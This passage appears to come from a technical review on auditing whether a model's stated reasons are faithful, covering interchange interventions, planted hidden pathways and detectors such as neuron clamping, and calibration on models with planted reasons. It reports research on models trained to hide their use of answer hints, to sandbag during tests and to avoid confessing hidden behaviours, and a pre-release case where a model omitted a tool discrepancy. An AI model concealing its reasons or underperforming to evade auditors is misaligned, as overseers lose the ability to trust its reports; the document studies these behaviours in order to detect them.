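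The calculation depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. The exchange formula requires rescaling it to length 1, which gives an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues incorrectly state that rescaling would make the loss larger. However, the misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled test, because removing its unused part leaves the same direction. The example therefore still supports the weaker objection that the test can fail to distinguish a genuine direction from a misleading one.

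Their broader argument doesn't depend on this calculation. Ordinary inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that the next layer doesn't use, and a genuine representation can lie partly along them. They therefore see the diagonal as a feature of the network's geometry rather than an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Exchanging the direction in the multilayer perceptron made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, compared with 74.8 percent for the direction in the residual stream. They interpret the 4.2 percent result as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage reduction in log-odds can reflect a very small change in probability. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 percent reduces the log-odds by about 50 percent.

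GPT-2, though, typically favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 percent reduction in log-odds would leave it favouring that name by about 6 to 1. This effect is real but usually too small to change the answer by itself. Makelov and colleagues argue that it still matters because several components often contribute to one answer.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change facts that GPT-2 XL recalled, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction could produce the source's answer without representing anything about landmarks or cities. The name experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

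Both groups agree that these directions exist and are common in multilayer perceptrons, but they disagree about what the directions mean. Makelov and colleagues concede that a perceptron could contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, in which case exchanging one of them would reveal something real, but they think it unlikely that this happens in so many perceptrons. An auditor can leave this question open, because two signals that cancel on every ordinary résumé have no combined effect on the model's decision about any applicant. Exchanging one of them therefore can't explain why the model rejected someone.

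Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation is not a decisive test either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the residual-stream direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7 percent versus 123.6 percent). The whole activation may carry other information that partly offsets the variable. A larger effect from a small subspace is therefore a reason to investigate, and a stronger one when the whole activation has no effect.

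### Harmless and harmful off-manifold states

In the two-number example, (0, 1) is an off-manifold state because no ordinary résumé produces it. Such states are hard to avoid. Suppose instead that ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the exchanged coordinates always contain the results of such exchanges.

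Grant and colleagues also measured this shift in language models with three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and exchanging a subspace found by Boundless DAS. With all three, the altered activations differed from ordinary ones more than sets of ordinary activations differed from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

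An off-manifold state is harmless if the ways it differs from natural states don't affect the computation under study. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 5 could create a combination of values that no real résumé produces, but the model would process it in the same way.

The difference between an altered representation and ordinary ones is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that ordinary inputs do not use. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three units, which chooses class A if the units' total is positive. Ordinary class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and ordinary class B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input gave a total of 0.5, so the network switched to A as expected. An ordinary class A input can produce the same total, but the altered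 input activated the third unit, which no ordinary input does. A difference of means can therefore mislead an auditor too, even though computing it involves no search for directions that produce the desired output.

An exchange can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the same example, the altered state led to A in some contexts and to a third answer in others, even though those contexts alone would not have produced the third answer. Similarly, an exchange on the screening model could have the predicted effect for nursing jobs and unpredictable effects for accounting jobs. Grant and colleagues note that testing every possible context is not feasible.

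Whether a hidden pathway is a problem depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to show that a subspace can control decisions may not care how it does so. But the claim that the model rejected an applicant for having too little experience is about the model's normal computation, so a hidden pathway would undermine the evidence for it.

### Keeping exchanges close to ordinary activations

Grant and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty to DAS training. For each exchange, they averaged ordinary activations that already had the combination of values the exchange was meant to create. If an exchange gives "enough experience" to an applicant whose name suggests a particular group, the target is the average activation of real applicants from that group who have enough experience. The training then minimises

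total loss = DAS loss + ε × (½ × squared distance − ½ × cosine similarity).

The distance and the cosine similarity compare the exchanged activation with the target, and ε sets the strength of the penalty. Grant and colleagues tested the penalty on the price-tagging game with a 7-billion-parameter model. With small values of ε, the exchanged activations moved closer to ordinary ones and accuracy did not fall.

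In a small artificial network, Grant and colleagues applied the penalty only along the directions that carried the variables and dropped the DAS loss. This reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The directions also worked better on a group of classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they warn that a hidden pathway may still be active even when divergence is smaller.

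Another approach, described in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), is to move an activation along the curved surface where ordinary activations lie, instead of in a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that straight-line changes produced predictions far from the intended ones, whereas following the curve kept them closer. This approach suits variables with many values, such as years of experience, because the auditor can estimate the curve from applicants across the whole range.

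### Planting hidden pathways in real models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which exchanges succeed through pathways the model does not normally use, so it is hard to tell whether a detector works. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, and two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

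Each pathway consisted of 24 artificial units. A unit measures the activation along one direction and outputs zero until the measurement passes a threshold:

a = max(0, u · x − b)

Here x is the input to one of the later multilayer perceptrons, u is the direction and b is the threshold. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value any of their test sentences produced. If the highest value were 5 and b were 5.2, the unit would output 0 on those sentences, but an exchange that raised the value to 6 would make it output 0.8 and push the model towards one of the answers. Liu and Chen confirmed that the added units changed none of the models' ordinary decisions.

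They planted four types of pathway:

- New units that are inactive on ordinary sentences.
- Units that push one existing neuron outside its usual range.
- Units that spread the same push over 64 existing neurons.
- Units that act on 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its usual range, so that only the combination is abnormal.

The results of about 1.4 million interventions were each compared with the planted units on and off. If an intervention produced the predicted answer only with the units on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

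### Why distance is a poor detector

An obvious way to look for hidden pathways is to measure how far the exchanged activation is from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a paper on a software library for studying reward models, describes a tool that flags exchanges that land far from ordinary activations, then labels them harmless if they have little effect and harmful if they have a large one. Nadaf calls this only a partial mitigation. An exchange through the model's normal mechanism should also have a large effect, so the tool can label a genuine result harmful. It can also miss a hidden pathway that a small change activates.

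Liu and Chen tested several distance measures on successful interventions. Each score in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction.

| Detector | Planted pathway pushes neurons outside their usual range | Every neuron stays within its usual range |
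|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, the nearest-activation distance scored below 0.5 for every model and every type of pathway. Exchanges that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were therefore usually closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's normal mechanism often needs a larger change.

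The distance scores were better, mostly between 0.5 and 0.85, when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and asked whether the pathway had supplied most of the preference for the answer. But an auditor draws conclusions mainly from successful interventions, where distance was least useful.

### Testing what happens after the exchange

Liu and Chen's own detector looks at the neurons that respond to the exchange instead of the exchanged activation. It has four steps:

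1. Run ordinary inputs and record the range of each later neuron separately for each answer, ignoring the most extreme 0.1 percent of values at either end.
2. Run the exchange and measure how strongly the model prefers its answer.
3. Repeat the exchange, but force each later neuron to stay within the range recorded for that answer.
4. Divide the loss of preference by the model's typical preference on ordinary inputs.

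Suppose an exchange makes the screening model prefer "advance" by 4 points, and clamping the neurons (forcing them into their usual ranges) reduces this preference to 1 point. If the model's typical preference is 3 points, the ratio is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, meaning that the part of the exchange's effect that depended on abnormal activity was as large as a typical preference. If the neurons were already within their usual ranges, clamping would change nothing and the ratio would be 0.

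Clamping scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, but some of these scores overstate how well the method works. When the pathway consists of new units that are normally inactive, clamping switches them off, and Liu and Chen used almost the same procedure to identify the wrong-mechanism successes. They describe these cases as a sanity check.

The results also vary between runs. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor, the clamping score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853. An auditor should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including the search for a subspace, before relying on a result.

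### The unsolved case

Clamping often fails when every neuron stays within its usual range. For example, two neurons might each normally range from 0 to 1 but never both be high on the same résumé. An exchange that sets both to 0.9 creates an abnormal combination, and clamping leaves it unchanged because each value is normal by itself. In the three larger models, clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on such pathways.

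To detect such combinations, Liu and Chen first compared the neurons' values with those in the 30 most similar ordinary runs that gave the same answer. They removed whatever did not fit the main patterns of variation in those runs, then clamped the neurons as before. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen2.5-7B on the "is" or "are" task. But on the pronoun task, the method scored only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B. None of the detectors reliably beat guessing for Qwen2.5-7B on that task, and Liu and Chen consider the problem open.

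### DAS prefers an easy shortcut

DAS can select a hidden pathway over the model's normal mechanism when the hidden pathway is easier to use. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models containing planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual ranges. On the pronoun task, the pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for the answer in 81 to 100 percent of successful exchanges. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was at most about 7 percent in GPT-2, where the normal signal was strong, but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

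Liu and Chen measured these rates on sentence pairs that were not used to train DAS. Good results on new pairs therefore don't rule out that the intervention works through a pathway the model does not normally use.

In another test, DAS was not allowed to use the 32 directions in which activations varied most, or the direction it had found in the unmodified model. This should have removed most of the genuine signal on the pronoun task. DAS still succeeded in 12 to 26 percent of cases in GPT-2 with the same three types of pathway, and the pathways supplied most of the preference in every success. If an auditor's search still succeeds after excluding the directions that seem to matter, the success may come from a hidden pathway rather than a second copy of the variable.

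In GPT-2, Liu and Chen then added a penalty for unusual activity in later neurons. Grant and colleagues' penalty applies to the exchanged activation itself, while this one applies to the effects of the exchange. On the pronoun task, it cut the share of successes that relied mainly on pathways the model does not normally use from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent. The success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent, so DAS had mostly switched to the model's normal mechanism.

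In the restricted search, the penalty made success less common, but at least 92 percent of the remaining successes on the pronoun task still relied mainly on the planted pathways. The penalty could not redirect DAS to the genuine signal when that signal was unavailable. Liu and Chen have not tested the penalty on larger models.

### Results in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what DAS can exploit, but not how often similar pathways exist in ordinary models. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the original models and counted the successes where clamping removed more than one typical preference. These made up at most 0.8 percent of successes in every model and task for standard methods, including whole-activation exchanges, differences of means and ordinary DAS.

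Liu and Chen restricted the DAS search in Pythia-6.9B by excluding the direction found by ordinary DAS and the single direction of greatest variation. DAS still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes exceeded the threshold. The genuine signal probably extended beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same restriction led to 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task, and 49 of them (32 percent) exceeded the threshold. These 49 are candidates for hidden pathways rather than confirmed cases, because later layers may respond to the clamping itself and exaggerate the loss.

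The low rates for standard methods are evidence only about pathways the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their usual ranges, but at most 2.6 percent when they stayed within them. So ordinary models could contain many pathways that keep neurons within their usual ranges without affecting the results. The test also covers only neurons in multilayer perceptrons at the final token position, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other positions. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies are likely to use for important decisions.

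### Checks before accepting an exchange

An auditor can run the following checks on the screening model, starting with the simplest:

1. Edit the résumé itself. If changing the name in the text affects no decisions but exchanging the name subspace affects many, a hidden pathway is a likely explanation. If both affect decisions, they may still do so by different routes.
2. Exchange the whole activation at the same location, preferably in the residual stream. This can expose a misleading direction like the diagonal. It can't settle the question by itself, since a direction that appears genuine may also have a larger effect than the whole activation.
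3. If the subspace is inside a multilayer perceptron, remove the part that can't affect the output and rescale the rest. A large drop suggests that the effect relied on an unused direction, but some misleading directions pass this test.
4. Run the control exchange with random directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses such a control to rule out effects from general disturbance. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular one, so it is unlikely to activate a specific hidden pathway.
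5. Record the distance from ordinary activations. This describes how unusual the exchanged state is, but a short distance is not evidence that the exchange worked normally.
6. Clamp later neurons to their usual ranges. This detects abnormal activity in individual neurons if the decision depends on it. The auditor should also plant a pathway in a copy of the model to confirm that the test can find it.
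7. Project the later activity onto ordinary patterns before clamping. This catches some abnormal combinations of normal values, but the results so far are too inconsistent to rule them out.
8. Repeat the exchange with other jobs and prompt templates. This can reveal side effects in the contexts tested, but not in others.

A hidden pathway could overturn the verdict in the worked example. The name exchange changed 62 of 200 decisions, compared with 8 for the control. If clamping reversed 50 of those 62 changes, the remaining 12 would not clearly exceed the control's 8, so the exchange would not show that names affect the model's ordinary decisions. The auditor would then have to withdraw the finding that "too little experience" is unfaithful, because an explanation can't be faulted for omitting a factor that mattered only during the experiment. But the experience exchange had little effect,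 so the stated reason would not become credible either, and the auditor would be left without a verdict.

The opposite mistake could do more harm. If exchanging experience changed decisions only through a pathway the model does not normally use, the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model's stated reason was accurate. The employer could then keep using a model that rejects people because of their names.

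The clamping test also covers only the decision. It requires ordinary runs that end in the same output, which are easy to find when the output is "advance" or "reject" but not when it is an explanation that the model can word in many ways. An auditor could group explanations by whether they mention the name, but Liu and Chen tested only choices between two words. Even if the decision passes the test, a change in the explanation after an exchange could therefore come from a hidden pathway.

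Editing the résumé doesn't create an artificial internal state, so the results of those edits remain valid even if the exchange fails these checks. If changing only the name in the text reliably changes decisions, and the explanations never mention the name, the auditor can still report that the explanations omit an influence. But the auditor loses the evidence about which internal variable carried that influence.

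## Trying the audit on models whose real reasons are known

In the worked example, the auditor concluded that "too little experience" was an unfaithful reason. Nobody can check this verdict directly, because the model's real reason is unknown. To measure how often the audit is wrong, the auditor has to run it on models whose real reasons are already known, usually because researchers trained those reasons into them. The results give a false alarm rate, which is the share of faithful models that the audit labels unfaithful, and a miss rate, which is the share of unfaithful models that it passes.

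An auditor needs both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate to interpret a verdict. Suppose the audit misses 20 percent of unfaithful models and wrongly flags 10 percent of faithful ones. If 20 of every 100 real models are unfaithful, the audit flags 16 of them and 8 of the 80 faithful models, so two thirds of its flags are correct. If only 5 of every 100 are unfaithful, it flags 4 of them and 9 or 10 of the 95 faithful models, so only about 30 percent of its flags are correct.

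Liu and Chen's planted pathways allow this kind of trial for one check on an exchange, but testing the whole audit requires models with planted reasons.

### Preferences planted by example

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each character's two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They rescaled the attribute values to make them comparable, and the character preferred the option with the higher weighted sum.

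Suppose there were only two attributes, and Macbeth's weights were −80 for ceiling height and 40 for walkability. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores −72 + 20 = −52. One with values of 0.2 and 0.3 scores −16 + 12 = −4, so Macbeth chooses it, whereas a model that relied on common sense would wrongly predict the first condo because it has higher ceilings and is in a more walkable area.

The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then used the models' new choices to estimate which weights the models were using. These estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked them to report the weights. The table shows how strongly the reports correlated with the weights behind the choices.

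| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After it learned the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the planted preferences, so guesswork does not explain the later accuracy. Still, with a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. The further training, which used the correct weights for half of the characters, raised the share to about 55 percent for the other half.

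In the last two rows, the models chose for new characters according to preferences they already had. These results are harder to interpret because general knowledge about what people like could produce both the choice and the report. Atkinson and colleagues suggest this explanation for their models, most of which gave reports somewhat better than chance before any training on preferences.

### Could the model be retrieving a fact about itself?

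Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that the random weights and separate conversations rule out the simplest explanations, but object that the training may also have changed what the model stores about its preferences. When the model reports Macbeth's weight for ceiling height, it may be retrieving a stored fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", without monitoring the process that makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

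The preferences are also stable across decisions, so an accurate report of them reveals little about any single decision. The screening model could correctly report that it usually gives experience the most weight and still have rejected a particular applicant because of their name.

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on internal states that cannot be inferred from the input alone, and the model must represent something about its own representations. To show why the second condition is hard to test, they describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. The rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything in the sense they mean.

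An audit of stated reasons can use a weaker standard. An employer needs the stated reason to change when the cause of the decision changes. A retrieved fact can meet this requirement if the model also uses that fact to decide, but not if training stored one copy of the preference for choosing and another for describing, a possibility Morris and Plunkett raised. The correlations above cannot distinguish these cases.

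### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause by planting the same kind of preferences in open Qwen3 models. To do this, they trained adapters, small sets of weights added to a model without changing its original weights. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the planted preferences.

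They saved this model at two points in its training. At the earlier checkpoint, its choices correlated with the planted preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. At the later one, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The two checkpoints make similar choices but differ greatly in the accuracy of their reports, which makes them a useful pair for testing an internal measure.

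The researchers first removed the adapter from successive layers. This affected the later checkpoint's choices and reports five or six layers earlier in the 64-layer network, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. To test whether location matters, they then trained adapters in only some layers of a 40-layer model, which had not reported accurately with an adapter in every layer. Its reports became markedly more accurate when the adapter was restricted to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but not when it was restricted to later layers. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the model can describe a preference only if it represents it early enough for its existing verbal mechanisms to use. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model that gave accurate reports also stored its preferences in early layers.

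### A similarity score and its limits

To test whether decisions and reports share a cause, Atkinson and colleagues trained a small adapter for one new character on each checkpoint, which produced a pair of models. They repeated this with other characters and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately.

They then estimated how much each part of the small adapter contributed to the decision, and separately to the report, by increasing the adapter's strength from zero to full and tracking the effect with gradients. Each model's score is the cosine similarity between these two sets of estimates. The score averaged 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.36).

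The results by layer followed a similar pattern. In the accurate models, the adapter contributed most to both the decision and the report at layer 38. In the inaccurate models, it contributed most to the report at layer 38 but to the decision at layer 49.

These scores are only estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the adapter. They ranked its weight matrices by importance for one task, switched off all but the highest-ranked, and ran the model on the other task. In the accurate models, 8 to 12 times fewer matrices were enough to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. So the parts that mattered for choosing were much more useful for reporting in these models, as we would expect if their reports were grounded.

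The evidence for grounding is still indirect. The same matrix could carry different information in the two tasks, and switching it on does not show whether changing one preference would change both the choice and the report. An interchange intervention on the preference would test this more directly. All 32 accurate models also share one checkpoint and all 32 inaccurate ones share another, so any other difference between the checkpoints could affect the score. Within the earlier checkpoint, where these differences are absent, similarity correlated only weakly with accuracy across 100 characters (0.197, interval 0.006 to 0.375).

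The score also can't reliably classify individual models. Its standard deviation was 0.26 among the accurate models, compared with 0.10 among the inaccurate ones. If both groups followed a normal distribution, a cut-off of 0.2 would reject about 30 percent of the accurate models and accept about 12 percent of the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues therefore present the score as a way to distinguish groups of models. They also caution that the preferences they tested are linear, have only five attributes and sit in adapters. The screening model's reasons may have none of these properties.

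### Models trained to hide a reason

Inaccurate reports in these experiments were a side effect of training, but Singhal and Kumar deliberately produced such reports in *Believe it or Not*. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to exploit answer hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that left the hints out. The trained model answered 98 percent of questions correctly with hints and 38 percent without them, and it never mentioned a hint.

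The search for the hidden process used transcoders, which are readable networks that imitate a model's computations. They had learned to imitate the original Gemma model, so wherever they failed to reproduce the trained model's activations, the trained model was probably doing new computation. These errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two transcoder features were active on every tested prompt in the trained model and on none in the original, so they may be part of the hiding mechanism.

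But the transcoders could not distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in answer format. The hint-specific signal was about a tenth as large as the total change from training. Singhal and Kumar also found that the errors followed almost the same pattern for correct and incorrect hints (correlation 0.971) and concluded that the model conceals hints regardless of their content, but the much larger general change could produce the same correlation. An auditor using this method could therefore flag an honest model that had only learned a new answer format. Removing the hints immediately shows the model's dependence on them.

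In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much tools that use a model's internals add to what an auditor can learn from its decisions and explanations. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a planted rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some learned to explain the rule correctly, some learned no explanations, and some learned to cite a false rule based on other information.

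A language model saw ten of the audited model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of evidence, and inferred a rule. A second language model used that rule to predict further decisions. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly, give or take about 2 percentage points.

| Extra evidence | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
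| What the model wrote when prompted for a reason | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Simple gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching, a refined gradient method, helped by about 4 to 6 points regardless of what the models had learned to write. Explanations helped more when they were true, but an auditor does not know in advance whether they are. Sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

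To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what determined each tool's scores in the car models. Whether a piece of information was in the planted rule explained 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching scores, but no more than 2.3 percent for the tools that did not use gradients directly. For most of those tools, the score depended mainly on which piece of information was being scored. This is the familiar gap between what a model represents and what it uses. The comparison did not include DAS, so it does not provide error rates for interchange interventions.

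### Models that predict the results of interventions

A model might also learn to predict what an intervention on it would do. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of replacing activations in the original. For example, they took an activation from the prompt "Rome is the capital of" and inserted it into "Paris is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would become. In another task, it had to predict how removing a hint would affect the answer to an exam question.

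| Predictions about Qwen3-8B | Exchanges, exactly right | Removed hints, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the same training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues interpret the copy's advantage over Llama as evidence of privileged access to its own internals. Responding to this line of research, Singh and colleagues argue that a model naturally processes its own kind of activations more easily than another model does, which need not involve introspection. The improvement from 5 to 64 percent may also look larger than it is, because about half of the exchanges left the answer unchanged, so always predicting "no change" could be right about half the time.

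An auditor could use such a copy to choose which exchanges to run first, but would still have to run them, because more than a third of the copy's predictions about exchanges were wrong. Li and colleagues say that high-stakes uses need more rigorous checks. Another limitation is that an employer reads the explanations of the deployed model, which has not had this training, rather than the copy's.

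### A calibration procedure

To calibrate the audit of the screening model, a separate team can plant different combinations of decision rule and explanation in models like it:

| What the decision depends on | What the explanation cites | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Experience | Accurate |
| Name | Experience | Unfaithful |
| Experience and name | Experience | Incomplete |
| Name | Name | Influence disclosed |

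The calibration then has six steps:

1. Train many models of each type, using résumés in which names and experience vary independently.
2. Edit résumés to confirm that each model learned its rule. Plunkett and colleagues compared reports with the weights their models had actually learned, because these differed from the planted ones.
3. Give some honest models harmless peculiarities, such as a new answer format or an unusual writing style.
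4. Develop the audit on one group of models and fix its thresholds. Use a different group for the final trial.
5. Label the final models with random codes, so that the auditor does not know which are honest or how many there are.
6. Report misses and false alarms separately, along with how often the audit reached no verdict. Run an audit that only edits résumés on the same models, to find out whether the exchanges add anything.

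Résumé edits can confirm that the name affects decisions, but not which internal variable carries its influence. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models store the planted rules in the form the researchers wrote them. We can therefore be more certain that the name mattered than that the model used a particular internal variable.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a blinded trial that shows why such trials need to include honest models. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained five models. Some sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests, and the others were benign but could have distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the models had been trained. In the first phase, it missed one sandbagger and flagged all three benign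 models, and these false alarms would not have been found if the trial had included only sandbaggers.

Taylor and colleagues point out that they had too few models to estimate error rates. Even 40 honest and 40 unfaithful models would leave considerable uncertainty. If the audit missed 8 of the unfaithful ones, the miss rate would be 20 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval from 10 to 35 percent. If it flagged 4 of the honest ones, the false alarm rate would be 10 percent, with an interval from 4 to 23 percent. Running more résumés through the same models would not narrow these intervals much, because the uncertainty comes from differences between models.

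### From planted reasons to learned ones

Planted reasons may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after training on a narrow topic. The average difference in activations revealed the topic, even on the first few words of unrelated web text. Adding this difference to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made it write about cakes in reply to unrelated requests. An AI investigator given this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as investigators who could only chat with the models.

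An audit of planted screening models might therefore succeed by detecting traces of recent training. A reason learned gradually, along with many other things, might not leave such traces. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of them, but sometimes also made the models learn the intended behaviour less well.

How researchers plant a behaviour can affect the results as much as which tool they use. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents that described it and others from example conversations. All were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. Across the tools tested, an AI investigator identified 51.3 percent of the behaviours in the easiest group, which had learned from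 documents, but only 22.2 percent in the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or altered activations raised the investigator's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent in the easiest group but lowered it by 3.8 points in the hardest.

Planted rules are also simpler than most real decisions. When Zhong and colleagues' models gave no explanations, relevance patching led to correct predictions in 96.6 percent of cases if the rule used one piece of information, but only 60.8 percent if it used four. A screening model could easily combine more than four pieces of information.

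Zhong and colleagues argue that failure on planted cases is still informative, because tools that struggle in a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is reasonable for their short rules, but planted reasons are not always easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to sandbag can do so without reasoning about it in writing, whereas one that developed the strategy itself might reveal it in its chain of thought. However, the second kind of model could also be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditor's methods.

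An auditor should plant reasons in several ways, including training that mixes in ordinary data, and report the error rates for each method separately. If the audit missed 10 percent of the unfaithful models made with one method and 50 percent of those made with another, an average of 30 percent would be misleading, because nobody knows which method produces models more like the one under audit.

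## Using such an audit before a model is released

Developers decide whether to release a model partly by how it behaves in tests. Those tests can mislead them if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, or if it gives a harmless reason for a harmful action. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal states before release and describes the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Most of this work is a search for information that a model represented but did not express. The same tools can also help with the separate task of checking the reasons it did express.

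### Translating activations into words

Anthropic's system cards rely heavily on natural language autoencoders, a method introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder of this kind consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first receives one activation and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Researchers train the two together and score them by how much of the variation between activations the reconstructions capture:

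score = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

As Šekrst and Geld warned, a description can score well and still contain false statements. One autoencoder's description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Such errors are common, and further training did not make them rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were right more often than specific details, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only statements about the input text. Statements about why the model did something can't be checked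 by rereading the input, so repetition may be a less reliable sign that they are true.

In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model stated its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A second method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, also traced the answer mainly to the earlier calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that other audits also use the descriptions to form a hypothesis and then test it another way.

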